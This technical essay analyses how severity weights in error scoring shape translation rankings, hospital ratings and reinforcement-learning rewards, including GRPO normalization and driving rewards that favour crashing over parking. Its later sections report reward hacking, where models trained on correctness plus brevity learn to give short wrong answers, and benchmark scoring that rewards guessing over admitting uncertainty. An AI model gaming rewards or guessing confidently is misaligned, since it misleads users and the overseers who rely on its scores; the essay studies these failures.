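When one system makes fewer minor errors and another makes fewer major ones, the break-even weight for a major error, relative to a minor one, is the difference in minor errors divided by the difference in major errors. Suppose one system makes 40 minor and 10 major errors, and another makes 60 minor and 6 major ones. The break-even weight is 20 ÷ 4 = 5. The second system ranks higher at any weight above 5, and the first at any weight below it.

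With three penalised tiers, a pair of systems no longer has a single break-even weight. If one system makes an extra critical error and the other makes two extra major errors and ten extra minor ones, they tie when the critical weight equals 2*w* + 10, where *w* is the major weight and the minor weight is 1. That is 20 when *w* is 5 and 30 when *w* is 10. *The General Stability of Ranking* (Chen and Jagadish, 2026) describes the general case, in which each pair of items divides the space of possible weights in two, with a different item ahead on each side.

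### The English-to-German ranking at other weights

Freitag and colleagues list how many penalty points per segment each system received for major errors and for minor ones. Dividing the major points by five gives the approximate number of major errors, which makes it possible to recalculate the ranking at other weights. These are the seven machine systems, under the names in the study:

| | Major errors per 100 segments | Minor points per 100 segments | Rank at 1:1 | Rank at 1:5 | Rank at 1:20 |
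|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tohoku | 18.8 | 114 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OPPO | 21.4 | 119 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| eTranslation | 23.6 | 116 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Tencent | 23.0 | 122 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Huoshan | 24.6 | 123 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Online-B | 26.8 | 120 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Online-A | 34.6 | 132 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Tohoku has the lowest figure in both columns, so it ranks above OPPO and every other machine at any weight for major errors. The three human translations in the study dominate all seven machines. Dominance determines the order in 17 of the 21 comparisons between machines.

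The order of the other four pairs depends on the weight. eTranslation and Tencent swap places at a major weight of about 10. Huoshan and Online-B swap at about 1.4, as do OPPO and eTranslation. Tencent and Online-B swap at about 0.5, which would make a major error less serious than a minor one. The ranking is the same at every weight between about 1.4 and 10, so the choice between five and the ten that the MQM standard then recommended made almost no difference for these systems.

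The break-even weights are less precise than they look, because the published figures are rounded to two decimal places. From rounding alone, the true weight for eTranslation and Tencent could be anywhere from 6 to 18. The major and minor points should also add up to each system's total, but for three systems, including Online-B, they exceed it by 0.06, which is too much to be due to rounding. If Online-B's total is right and its minor points are wrong, it swaps places with Huoshan at a weight of about 3.6 instead of 1.4.

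The columns also include the study's two special weights. Dividing by five treats each 25-point penalty for a garbled segment as five major errors. If that penalty stayed at 25 while the ordinary major weight changed, the break-even weight for OPPO and eTranslation would fall from 1.4 to almost zero, because eTranslation produced more garbled segments.

In the minor column, most punctuation errors count for only a tenth of a point, and Tohoku made about five times as many of them as OPPO. Tohoku leads OPPO at any major weight, but that lead would disappear if each punctuation error counted for a little over half a point.

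### Where major errors decide nearly everything

In the Chinese-to-English results, the ten sets of translations lose similar amounts to minor errors, between 0.74 and 0.82 points per segment. The number of major errors varies more, from 0.54 to 1.02 per segment. One of the two human translations loses the most points to minor errors, but it would still rank second with any weight above about 0.2 for major errors.

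About half of the 45 pairs involve a trade-off between the two tiers, many more than in English to German. But almost all of these have a break-even weight of 1.5 or less, so no plausible weight would reverse their order.

The exception is Tencent and OPPO, which swap places at a weight of almost exactly five. Tencent's published total is 5.19 and OPPO's is 5.20, so the choice of weight decides which of them comes fifth. The ranking alone does not show that this position is much less secure than the others.

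### Interpreters and machines

Ding (2026), in *Machine interpreting competitiveness*, compared five commercial speech-translation systems with 26 human interpreters, 14 of them professionals and 12 advanced students. They all interpreted two halves of a prepared speech and two halves of an unscripted interview from English into Chinese. Two experts marked the errors in meaning as major or minor. Ding used an exchange rate of five, the most common answer when ten practising interpreters were asked informally how many minor errors equal a major one. She then repeated the comparison at other rates. These are the numbers of human interpreters that the system called System B outperformed:

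| | 3:1 | 5:1 | 10:1 | Major errors only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, first half | 22 | 22 | 22 | 21 |
| Speech, second half | 22 | 21 | 18 | 15 |
| Interview, first half | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Interview, second half | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Three of the four rows barely change. The exception is System B in the second half of the speech, which drops from beating 85% of the interpreters to beating 58%, although its output is the same.

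The ranking depends on the weight because some interpreters made fewer major errors than System B but more minor ones. System B made five major errors and ten minor ones in this half. One interpreter made two major errors and 23 minor ones. That is three fewer major errors and 13 more minor ones, so the break-even weight is 13 ÷ 3, or about 4.3. This interpreter loses to the machine at 3:1 and beats it at 5:1. Three others have break-even weights of about 5.5, 6 and 6.5, assuming none of them added serious falsehoods, which the published table doesn't list. They overtake the machine between 5:1 and 10:1, which accounts for the fall from 21 to 18.

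Interpreters under pressure tend to drop details, such as an item in a list. The eight best interpreters averaged about ten minor omissions each in this half of the interview, while System B made none. But System B made four major errors of meaning or logic, compared with the interpreters' average of 1.2. A higher weight on major errors therefore favours the interpreters in this half. In the second half, it favours another machine, System E, which beats nine interpreters when major and minor errors are weighted 3:1 and twelve when only major errors count.

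Ding concludes that the main pattern is not sensitive to the weighting. That is right for the contrast between the speech and the interview, since System B does far better on the speech at every rate. The comparison between the machine and people on a particular passage is more sensitive to the weighting.

### A stability test that doesn't settle the question

Qian, Orăsan and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation*, also used a stability test, in this case to support weights of 1, 5 and 10 for minor, major and critical errors. Their data were 5,538 emotional posts from the Chinese social network Weibo, translated by Google Translate. Professional translators had marked the errors that changed the emotion.

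The researchers drew two random samples of 5,000 posts, scored them, ranked the scores and measured the correlation between the two rankings. They repeated this 1,000 times for each set of weights. The correlation averaged 0.27 for 1:5:10 and about 0.05 for each of the alternatives, 1:3:9, 1:5:15 and 1:5:25. The researchers concluded that 1:5:10 was the most stable.

The result is hard to interpret because the two random samples contain different posts, and the paper doesn't explain how they were matched. A correlation between two rankings requires pairing each item in one with an item in the other. Pairing the posts in the random order in which they were drawn should give a correlation near zero whatever the weights, while pairing them in order of score should give one near 1.

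The drop in correlation from 0.27 to 0.05 is also suspiciously large. Changing the weights from 1:5:10 to 1:5:15 affects only critical errors, so any two posts without one stay in the same order. Even 0.27 would be low for a ranking described as stable. A more direct test would have been to score the same posts with both sets of weights and compare the two orders.

Qian and colleagues also made this choice because it gave scores between −100 and 0, a convenient range for the prompts they wanted to use.

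### Hospital ratings

Hospital ratings are an example of weighted scores that also determine a category or a payment. The US government gives hospitals one to five stars based on 49 measures in five groups. Four of the groups, including deaths and safety, have a weight of 0.22 each, and the fifth, timely and effective care, has a weight of 0.12. *Concordance of Hospital Ranks and Category Ratings Using the Current Technical Specification* (Barclay, Dixon-Woods and Lyratzopoulos, 2022) recalculated the ratings of 3,339 hospitals with equal weights.

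When the weights changed, the average hospital moved only 2.6 places on a scale of 100, but 24.5% of hospitals received a different number of stars. Many hospitals are close to a boundary between two ratings, so a small change in score can move them across it. Changing how each measure was converted to a common scale had a larger effect than changing the weights, giving 55.4% of hospitals a different rating.

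PSI-90, an American index of harm to hospital patients, is a closer parallel to severity weights. It originally weighted events by how common they were. According to *The problem with composite indicators*, pressure ulcers had 18 times the weight of hip fractures after surgery. A later version also weighted events by how much harm they do. Chen, Rosen and colleagues (2016) compared the original index with a harm-based one for 132 veterans' hospitals. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.67. In public reports, 5% of the hospitals would have changed category, but 15% would have faced a different financial penalty.

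In *Measurement matters*, Vsevolozhskaya, Manz and colleagues (2021) applied four years of penalty rules to the same hospital data. The rules penalise the worst-scoring quarter of hospitals, or 426 in this sample. Only 169 hospitals were penalised under both the 2016 and 2017 rules. The researchers attribute this difference to new weights within PSI-90.

### Large weights and noise

A score is also uncertain because it comes from a sample of text. Another sample from the same system would contain slightly different numbers of errors. If errors are rare and independent, the number in each tier approximately follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. Since each tier again contributes its variance times the square of its weight, the variance of the total is approximately:

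variance = (minor weight² × minor errors) + (major weight² × major errors) + (critical weight² × critical errors)

Suppose a sample has 300 minor errors, 60 major ones and 4 critical ones. At 1:5:25, the tiers contribute 300, 300 and 100 points, for a total of 700. Their contributions to the variance are 300, 1,500 and 2,500. Critical errors therefore supply 14% of the score but 58% of its variance. Other weights give different results for the same errors:

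| Weights | Total points | Critical share of points | Critical share of variance | Standard deviation, as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:5:10 | 640 | 6% | 18% | 7% |
| 1:5:25 | 700 | 14% | 58% | 9% |
| 1:10:100 | 1,300 | 31% | 86% | 17% |

With weights of 1:10:100, most of the uncertainty comes from the four errors weighted 100. One more or one fewer of these changes the total as much as 100 minor errors would.

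A high weight on critical errors can still be right. If a critical error really is as bad as 100 minor ones, a lower weight makes scores steadier but understates the harm of critical errors. The remedy is to test on more text, or to run a separate test with many passages that are likely to cause critical errors. Even a twofold difference in critical errors is hard to detect in a small sample. Counts of four and eight could easily differ by chance, and a twofold difference would need about three times as much text to reach the usual threshold of statistical significance.

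The same calculation shows that the break-even weight of ten for eTranslation and Tencent is unreliable. Over the 1,418 segments of the English-to-German test, eTranslation made about 335 major errors and Tencent about 326. If errors were independent, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 26, so the study can't establish which of the two makes fewer major errors.

Real errors aren't fully independent. A difficult sentence can produce several at once, so the total is less certain than the formula implies. But when systems translate the same text, the difficult sentences are the same for each, which makes the difference between their totals more certain. Freitag and colleagues recommend comparing systems on the same sentences, with the same raters where possible. They estimated that closely reproducing their full ranking would take about 950 ratings per system for English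 to German and 3,700 for Chinese to English.

Annotators also add noise. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025), professional translators marked errors in the same translations one at a time and in side-by-side pairs. When an annotator marked an error in wording that two Chinese-to-English systems shared, they marked it in both translations 27% of the time when they saw them separately and 67% of the time when they saw them together. Marking a shared error in only one translation makes the systems look different where they are the same. The rankings of the systems were mostly the same in both formats, but a difference between a human translation and one by GPT-4 that looked statistically significant when translations were marked one at a time disappeared when they were marked in pairs.

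### What to report

A report should give the length of the text as well as the number of errors in each tier. It should count special cases, such as garbled segments and punctuation, separately, because readers can't extract them from the totals. Ding also recommends reporting the types of error, since a distortion may give listeners false information, whereas an omission leaves them with less.

For two systems next to each other in the ranking, a report can add the break-even weight or state that one dominates the other.

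Chen and Jagadish measure the stability of a whole ranking with a single figure, the share of acceptable weights that produce that ranking. If a client would accept any major weight from 1 to 10, the order of the seven German systems holds over about 96% of that range. But Chen and Jagadish treat each set of weights as a direction in space and sample the directions evenly, which gives only about 78%. Anyone who reports such a figure should therefore explain how they chose the weights to test. Chen and Jagadish also propose a version that gives partial credit to similar rankings, so that a swap near the bottom lowers the figure less than a change of winner.

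The organisers of AI contests could run such checks before announcing a winner. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) describes one run afterwards, for 11 teams with separate scores for planning and execution. Varying the weights and the scale of one component produced rankings that, on average, put about four in five pairs of teams in the same order as the official ranking. The paper recommends publishing such a check alongside the official ranking.

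Each count and each difference between systems needs an interval showing how much it could vary by chance. A simple way to calculate one is to resample whole documents, which keeps errors from the same difficult passage together. For rare errors, the Poisson distribution gives a rough guide. If a sample contains four critical errors, the long-run average for samples of that size could plausibly be anywhere from about one to ten. If it contains none, the average could still be as high as about three.

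## What a fixed weight tells an optimizer to do

A training algorithm adjusts the model to raise its score, and the severity weights determine which changes count as improvements. The algorithm doesn't use break-even weights or error margins, which help a person choose between finished systems.

Under MQM's default weights, a change that removes 26 minor errors from a page but adds one critical error lowers the penalty by one point, so training will tend to reinforce it. This trade is more serious than the earlier one of six minor errors for one major error.

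Real changes are rarely so concentrated. A freer style might prevent some minor errors and, very occasionally, cause a critical one, but the same arithmetic applies to the averages. A habit that causes one critical error per 100 pages adds an average penalty of 0.25 points a page, so it improves the score if it prevents more than one minor error every four pages. Someone who checked ten pages would have about a 90% chance of seeing only the improvement.

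### The cheapest points

A weight sets how many points removing an error gains, but not how hard the error is to remove. The best target for training is the error with the highest ratio of weight to difficulty. Suppose the same amount of training could remove either 40 minor errors with a weight of 1 each or one critical error with a weight of 25. Removing the minor errors would gain 40 points and removing the critical error would gain 25, so the critical error would be the better target only if its weight were above 40.

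In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied this problem in the design of pay. They modelled an employee who has several duties and earns a bonus for measured results. The employee puts more effort into each duty until the extra pay is no longer worth the extra effort. If the duties share the same limited hours, raising the bonus for one reduces the effort spent on the others. In one of their examples, a teacher paid by test scores may spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking. They concluded that a fixed wage can work better than a bonus when an important part of the job is hard to measure.

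The effective weight of an error also depends on how reliably it is detected. If an automatic marker finds 95% of minor errors but only half of the critical ones, the average penalty is 0.95 points for a minor error and 12.5 for a critical one. In training, a critical error then counts about 13 times as much as a minor one, although the ratio on the published scale is 25.

A model doesn't tire or dislike work, so "difficulty" means something else here. Part of it is rarity. Suppose a model makes a certain error with probability *p*, and training adjusts the log-odds of that error. The average push against the error is:

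push = weight × *p* × (1 − *p*)

| Error | Weight | Share of outputs with the error | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Critical | 25 | 1% | 0.25 |
| Critical | 25 | 0.1% | 0.025 |

A critical error that appears in one output in a hundred gets no more correction than a minor error that appears in every second output. If the critical error appears in only one output in a thousand, it gets a tenth as much. This simple account treats errors as independent, but in a real network, correcting one error can affect others.

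*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) analyses what happens when one reward is easier to earn than another. In one example, a policy can aim for short answers or for correct ones. Aiming for short answers always produces a short answer, which is also correct 10% of the time. Aiming for correct answers produces a correct one 91% of the time and a short one 10% of the time. If each property earns one point, the first strategy averages 1.10 points and the second 1.01. The paper proves that an idealised version of GRPO then trains the policy to aim for short answers, even if the policy starts out mostly aiming for correct ones.

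A different weight would change the result. With these numbers, aiming for a correct answer scores higher if correctness has more than about 1.1 times the weight of brevity. On harder problems, where aiming for a correct answer yields one only 19% of the time, correctness would need more than ten times the weight of brevity, but a fixed weight has to be the same for both kinds of problem.

In the experiments, a small Qwen model was asked for the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21. After training only for correctness, it worked through the problem and reached the right answer, 4. After training on correctness plus brevity, it just answered 1. A larger model, given four attempts at each problem, solved 22% of them after training on the sum of the two scores, compared with 58% when only correct answers could earn the brevity point. Lowering the weight on brevity delayed the collapse but didn't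 prevent it, and a weight that was safe for one size of model failed for another. In experiments with rubrics, models have collected easy points in much the same way.

### How sure a model should be

Severity weights also determine when a risk is worth taking. Suppose an idiom has two possible readings, and a translation model has a probability *p* of choosing the right one. A vague rendering always loses one point as a minor error. Choosing a reading loses nothing if it is right and five points, as a major error, if it is wrong. The average loss from choosing is 5 × (1 − *p*) points, so choosing beats the vague rendering when *p* is above 80%. If a major error deducted ten points, the threshold would be 90%.

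Question answering has the same structure. Let a right answer earn 1 point, a wrong one lose *L* points and "I don't know" earn 0. An answer with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − *L* × (1 − *p*) on average. This is positive when

*p* > *L* ÷ (1 + *L*)

| Cost of a wrong answer | Answer if confidence exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 25 | 96% |

C. K. Chow worked out in 1970 when a pattern-recognition machine should reject an input instead of guessing. Charles Elkan gave a general formula for unequal costs in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001). He recommended training a classifier to estimate probabilities and applying the costs afterwards, so that changing the costs wouldn't require retraining. A reward with a fixed penalty instead trains one threshold into the model.

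Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argued that most tests of language models set the penalty for a wrong answer at zero. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine marked answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, even a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning credit, so on average it scores better than "I don't know". When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, and to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. A model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that admits when it is unsure, so a developer who optimizes for these tests has a reason to encourage guessing. This explains why guessing might survive training, but it doesn't show how much of any particular model's guessing is due to the scoring.

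Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question and deducting *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. (The paper pairs a threshold of 75% with a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.) Because each question would state its threshold, one model could do best at every threshold. They accept that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm a wrong answer does, but consider this impractical because the harm depends on the user and the application. They would settle for explicit thresholds, even arbitrary ones.

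Their analysis treats all errors as equally bad. Suppose instead that 90% of a model's wrong answers lose 1 point and 10% lose 25. The average penalty is 3.4 points, so the threshold is 77%. If the model can't tell which questions are dangerous, it will do best by applying that threshold to all of them. It will then be too cautious about a film's release date, where 50% would be enough, and not cautious enough about a drug dose, where the threshold should be 96%.

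One prominent test, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), does penalize wrong answers. It asked models 6,000 difficult factual questions and told them that abstaining was better than being wrong. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. A wrong answer therefore lowers the score as much as a right one raises it, and the confidence threshold for answering is 50%. The instructions didn't state that threshold. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a model that abstained from every question would have come fourth.

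Results from late 2026 are much better. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Artificial Analysis' revised version of the test, with a score of 54. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answers the most questions correctly, 68%, but scores 46, so it gets about 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's published figures imply that it gets about 59% right and 5% wrong. The break-even penalty for this pair is therefore about half a point, and Claude Fable 5.1 would rank higher if the penalty were smaller than that.

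The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers as a share of all wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions. The rate is 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. On the earlier question set, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a fall from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort.

These rates don't show how the developers trained the models, including what penalties they used. A low rate could come from a penalty for wrong answers, from examples of good abstentions or from a model that follows the test's instructions closely. The rate doesn't identify the model's confidence threshold for answering either. For example, two models with accurate confidence might both answer only when they are more than 50% confident. Each gets 100 questions and skips 50 because it has only a 5% chance of answering them correctly.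 On the other 50, one model is 60% confident and gets 20 wrong, for a hallucination rate of 29%. The other is 95% confident and gets two or three wrong, for a rate of about 5%.

How a test combines its scores can also move the threshold. Artificial Analysis's overall Intelligence Index gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10% and the share of failures that are not hallucinations a weight of 5%. A wrong answer lowers the second figure more when the model has few failures. Under these same weights, a model with 60% right and 5% wrong raises its index by answering one more question only if its confidence is above about 60%, while the threshold for a model with 20% right and 10% wrong is about 40%.

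### Compromises that no weight selects

So far, changing the weight has at least offered a way to change the outcome. Sometimes no weight produces the outcome a designer wants. Suppose a model can learn one of three styles, with these errors in a long manual:

| | Critical errors | Minor errors | Penalty at 15 | Penalty at 20 | Penalty at 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
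| Mixed | 1 | 25 | 40 | 45 | 50 |
| Free | 2 | 0 | 30 | 40 | 50 |

The last three columns give the penalty at different weights for a critical error, with a minor error weighted at 1. The mixed style has a lower penalty than the literal style only if a critical error is weighted below 15, and a lower penalty than the free style only if it is weighted above 25. No weight meets both conditions, so the mixed style never has the lowest penalty. Yet neither of the other styles is better on both kinds of error, because the literal style has more minor errors and the free style has more critical ones.

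On a graph of critical errors against minor ones, the midpoint of a straight line between the literal and free styles has one critical error and 20 minor ones. The mixed style also has one critical error but 25 minor ones, so it lies on the worse side of the line. No fixed weight selects it, because minimizing a weighted sum can only select options on the outer edge. *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives* (Indraneel Das and John Dennis, 1997) analyses this limitation.

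Someone could still reasonably prefer the mixed style. A buyer who rejects any manual with more than one critical error or more than 30 minor errors would accept only the manual in the mixed style. Developers who want that outcome need a rule other than a weighted sum, such as a limit on the number of errors in each tier.

However, a model that used the literal style for half its manuals and the free style for the other half would average one critical error and 20 minor ones per manual. That is the same number of critical errors as the mixed style and five fewer minor ones. If only the total number of errors matters, nothing is lost when the weighted sum rules out the mixed style. But if two critical errors in one manual are more than twice as bad as one, the mixed style might be better.

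The more practical problem is that a small change in the weight can switch the best style from one extreme to the other. At a critical weight of 19, the free style is best, with two critical errors, and at 21 the literal style is best, with no critical errors and 40 minor ones. A developer who finds the first too dangerous and the second too clumsy can't get something in between by choosing a weight of 20, where the two extremes tie.

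The usual penalty for drifting from the original model makes the jump more gradual. In theory, the best policy under such a penalty multiplies the original probability of each option by *e* raised to the power of reward ÷ β, where β is the strength of the penalty. If the three styles start out equally likely and β is 5, the model uses the free style 51% of the time at a weight of 19 and 34% at a weight of 21. If β is 0.5, the figures are 98% and 2%. Two developers with the same severity weights can therefore get a gradual shift or a sudden reversal depending on β, which has nothing to do with severity.

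### When training cancels the weight

These calculations assume that the weights have their full effect on the model, which research on image classifiers had already given reason to doubt. Developers often weight training examples in the *loss*, the number that training is meant to reduce. In *What Is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2019), Jonathon Byrd and Zachary Lipton found that such weights affected deep networks early in training but had less and less effect as it continued.

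A network large enough to fit every training example doesn't have to get one wrong to get another right. Under the usual loss, an example's pull on the network shrinks exponentially as its *margin* (roughly, how firmly the network favours the right answer) grows. An example with a weight of 25 therefore has the same pull as an ordinary one once its margin is 3.2 units larger, because *e*^3.2 is about 25. That difference is large relative to margins of around 5 but small relative to margins of around 50.

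Byrd and Lipton could restore part of the effect with a penalty on large parameters, but developers still had to guess how large a penalty would produce the intended weighting. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, traced the problem to the shape of the loss. The weights kept their effect with a loss whose gradient shrinks more slowly as the margin grows. For example, if the gradient falls with the square of the margin, a weight of 25 makes the margin five times as large, however long training lasts.

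Reinforcement learning can cancel the weight in a different way when GRPO rescales rewards within each group of outputs. Suppose a model produces eight translations of a sentence. Seven have no errors and one has a single error with a penalty of *L* points. The average reward is −*L*/8, so the bad translation is 7*L*/8 below average. The standard deviation is √7 × *L*/8. GRPO divides the bad translation's difference from the average by the standard deviation, which gives −√7, or about −2.65, whatever the value of *L*.

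| Error in one of the eight | Signal after subtracting the average | Signal after also dividing |
|---|---|---|
| Minor (1 point) | −0.875 | −2.65 |
| Major (5 points) | −4.375 | −2.65 |
| Critical (25 points) | −21.875 | −2.65 |

Suppose that 100 prompts each produce one bad translation out of eight, with a minor error for 90 prompts and a critical one for 10. Without the division, critical errors supply 250 of the 340 penalty points behind the training signal, or 74%. With it, they supply 10%, the same as their share of the prompts. If all eight translations of a sentence contain the same critical error, none scores differently from the average, and training does not correct the error with or without the division.

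The weights still matter when one group contains errors of different severity. If one of the eight translations has a critical error, another has a minor error and six are clean, the signals are −2.64, +0.27 and +0.40, respectively. If the critical error is replaced with a major one, they are −2.59, −0.15 and +0.46. Raising the weight of the more serious error from 5 to 25 therefore hardly changes how strongly training discourages it. It mainly affects the translation with the minor error, which training now mildly encourages because the group's average has fallen below its score. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) mentions the same risk for rewards in general, that the reward on the largest scale dominates the shared standard deviation.

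Smaller groups lose even more information. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two outputs per prompt, the better one gets +1 and the worse one −1, whether they differ by one point or 25.

The division also inflates small weights. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) proves this for AI agents that receive a small bonus for predictions on top of a reward for completing the task. When every attempt in a group fails, the bonus can be the main thing that differs between them, and the division scales it up to full size however small its weight. This may partly explain why a lower weight on brevity only delayed the collapse that Li and colleagues observed. If all eight answers to a hard problem are wrong and one is short, the short one gets +2.65 whether brevity is worth a full point or a tenth of one. It can't be the whole explanation,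 because in their model equal weights favour short answers even without the division.

The simplest remedy is to drop the division, as Liu and colleagues did in 2025 in a variant called Dr. GRPO. Tests of this have had mixed results. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that it improved both quality and variety when the reward was a noisy, finely graded score from another model, but made little difference when the reward was sparse and noise-free. When several outputs are about equally good, dividing by the tiny spread in their rewards magnifies the noise. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) gives an example in which one group has rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 and another has 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. After the division, both become −1.22, 0 and +1.22. In that paper's test, the model improved faster when a fixed multiplier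 replaced the division. But *GDPO* (2026) found that dropping the division improved neither training nor later test results.

*GDPO* proposes normalizing each reward separately before adding them up, then rescaling the totals across the whole batch of prompts. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves that this can keep information that ordinary GRPO discards. Under a 1:25 scale, a text with 25 minor errors and a text with one critical error have the same total, so GRPO must treat them alike, while separate normalization can distinguish them. The method doesn't always help. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, discusses it under the heading "The Per-Channel Idea That Failed".

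If a developer treats minor and critical errors as separate rewards and applies the severity weights before normalizing each reward, the normalization cancels the weights. In the group with one critical error, one minor error and six clean texts, both bad texts then get an advantage of −2.27, whereas ordinary GRPO gives them different advantages. If the developer normalizes first and then multiplies the minor-error reward by 1 and the critical-error reward by 25, the difference in severity is preserved, even between prompts.

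The most direct evidence that the division can harm safety comes from a driving system. *Plan-R1* (Tang, Kan and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to plan a car's path, with rewards for progress, comfort and keeping to the speed limit. A collision or leaving the road reduced the reward to zero, regardless of comfort. But nearly 80% of the groups contained no safety violation, and in those groups the division turned slight differences in comfort into signals as large as those for a crash.

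Tang and colleagues compared standard GRPO with a version that subtracts the average and divides by a fixed constant. Higher scores are better:

| | Collision avoidance | Speed limit | Progress | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 94.83 | 96.57 | 91.64 | 85.61 |
| Standard GRPO | 93.87 | 99.65 | 94.11 | 88.65 |
| Fixed constant | 97.32 | 99.45 | 91.94 | 91.23 |

Standard GRPO improved the overall score, but collision avoidance got slightly worse. That drop could be chance. The percentages are consistent with a test of 261 scenarios, so the drop would be only two or three scenarios. The gap between the two versions of GRPO is more convincing, at about nine scenarios. Using the fixed constant reduced collisions but lost most of the gain in progress, which matches the priority built into the reward from the start.

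## The accident rate that a driving reward accepts

In Plan-R1, a collision reduced the whole reward to zero. Many other driving rewards add points for progress or arrival and subtract a fixed penalty for a crash. Developers can use those values to calculate, before training, the accident rate at which the expected penalty cancels out the points from driving.

### Parking, arriving and crashing

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, calculate the total reward for a car that stays parked, a car that reaches its destination and a car that drives well until it crashes halfway. They then look for the probability of success, *p*, at which driving and parking are worth the same:

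parked = *p* × success + (1 − *p*) × crash

Solving for *p* gives:

*p* = (parked − crash) ÷ (success − crash)

Suppose that a trip is 10 km long, and that arriving earns 10 points, crashing loses 50 and parking earns nothing. Driving and parking have the same expected reward when *p*, the probability of arriving, is 50 ÷ 60, or 0.83. The failure rate at which acting and not acting have equal expected reward is called the *indifference point*, and here it is one crash in six trips. If the crash happens halfway through a trip, the six trips cover 55 km. Driving therefore has the higher expected reward as long as the car averages more than 55 km per collision, a threshold at which a commuter who drove 55 km a day would crash once a day on average.

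To raise the figure to 500,000 km, the reward would have to balance one crash against 49,999.5 successful trips. At 10 points a trip, the crash penalty would be 499,995, about 10,000 times the original. The car would then need a success rate of at least 99.998% for driving to earn more reward than parking.

Trip length also matters. If a developer reuses the rewards of 10 and −50 for 1 km trips, the indifference point is still one crash in six trips, which is now one crash every 5.5 km.

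The same arithmetic gave the confidence threshold for answering a question, where "I don't know" took the place of parking. It also reverses the trade-off questions put to clients, because it starts with the weights and works out the preference they imply.

### What published rewards allowed

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten of them closely, usually with the authors' help. They could score the three trips using the reward functions from nine of the ten. Seven of those nine functions, all published by 2020, gave more points for a trip that ended in a crash than for staying parked.

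One of the seven came from the paper that introduced CARLA, a popular driving simulator. It gave one point for each metre of progress and subtracted 0.00002 points for total damage to the car. The two rewards that did rank parking above crashing came from a system for crossing intersections and a system for driving through crowds. These are the totals that Knox and colleagues estimated:

| | Parked | Crash halfway | Success | Distance per collision at the indifference point |
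|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | 0 | 501 | 1,003 | none, since crashing beats parking |
| Intersections | −1 | −10.1 | 0.8 | 0.11 km |
| Crowds | −120 | −2,342 | −31 | 1.02 km |

(For the crash in the crowd, the paper prints −515.71, but its formula and its other results require about −2,342.)

The researchers roughly estimated how often drunk Americans aged 16 or 17 crash, and all nine rewards allowed a higher crash rate than that. The strictest, designed for driving among crowds, allowed a rate about 2,000 times as high.

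The comparison with human drivers is somewhat unfair because the human figures include only collisions reported to the police, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing game. The intersection and crowd rewards also covered 20 and 40 metres of difficult driving, where a crash is more likely than on an average stretch of road. Still, the intersection reward favoured setting off even if the car crashed in nearly one in six crossings, a rate that would probably be unacceptable by any comparison.

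The time limit in the crowd reward also changes the exchange rate, though it seems unrelated to safety. The reward subtracted one point per second, so a parked car lost 120 points over the two-minute limit. With a four-minute limit, it would lose 240 points, and the distance per collision would fall from 1.02 km to 0.42 km. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, describe the extreme case, in which an obstacle blocks the road and the car scores better by driving into it than by waiting.

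The way teams design rewards helps explain why the weights are so low. All eight teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the weights or terms by trial and error until the car learned to drive satisfactorily. Weights chosen this way suit a particular algorithm and length of training, and don't necessarily reflect how bad a crash is.

Newer methods start from people's preferences. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) uses a person's comparisons to narrow the set of acceptable weights. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) measures how well a reward agrees with a person's preferences between distributions of outcomes. Probabilities help because a judgement about one crash in 50,000 trips can determine the ratio between the weights, which a simple ordering of outcomes can't.

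### The car that never moves

A practical argument for a low crash penalty is that a high one can stop a policy from learning to drive. An untrained policy crashes constantly, so under a high penalty it may learn to stay parked, which does score better at its current skill level. It then never gets the practice it needs. In the 10 km example, a policy that crashes on half its trips averages −20 points a trip, so parking is better. Driving would score better than parking only if the crash penalty were below 10.

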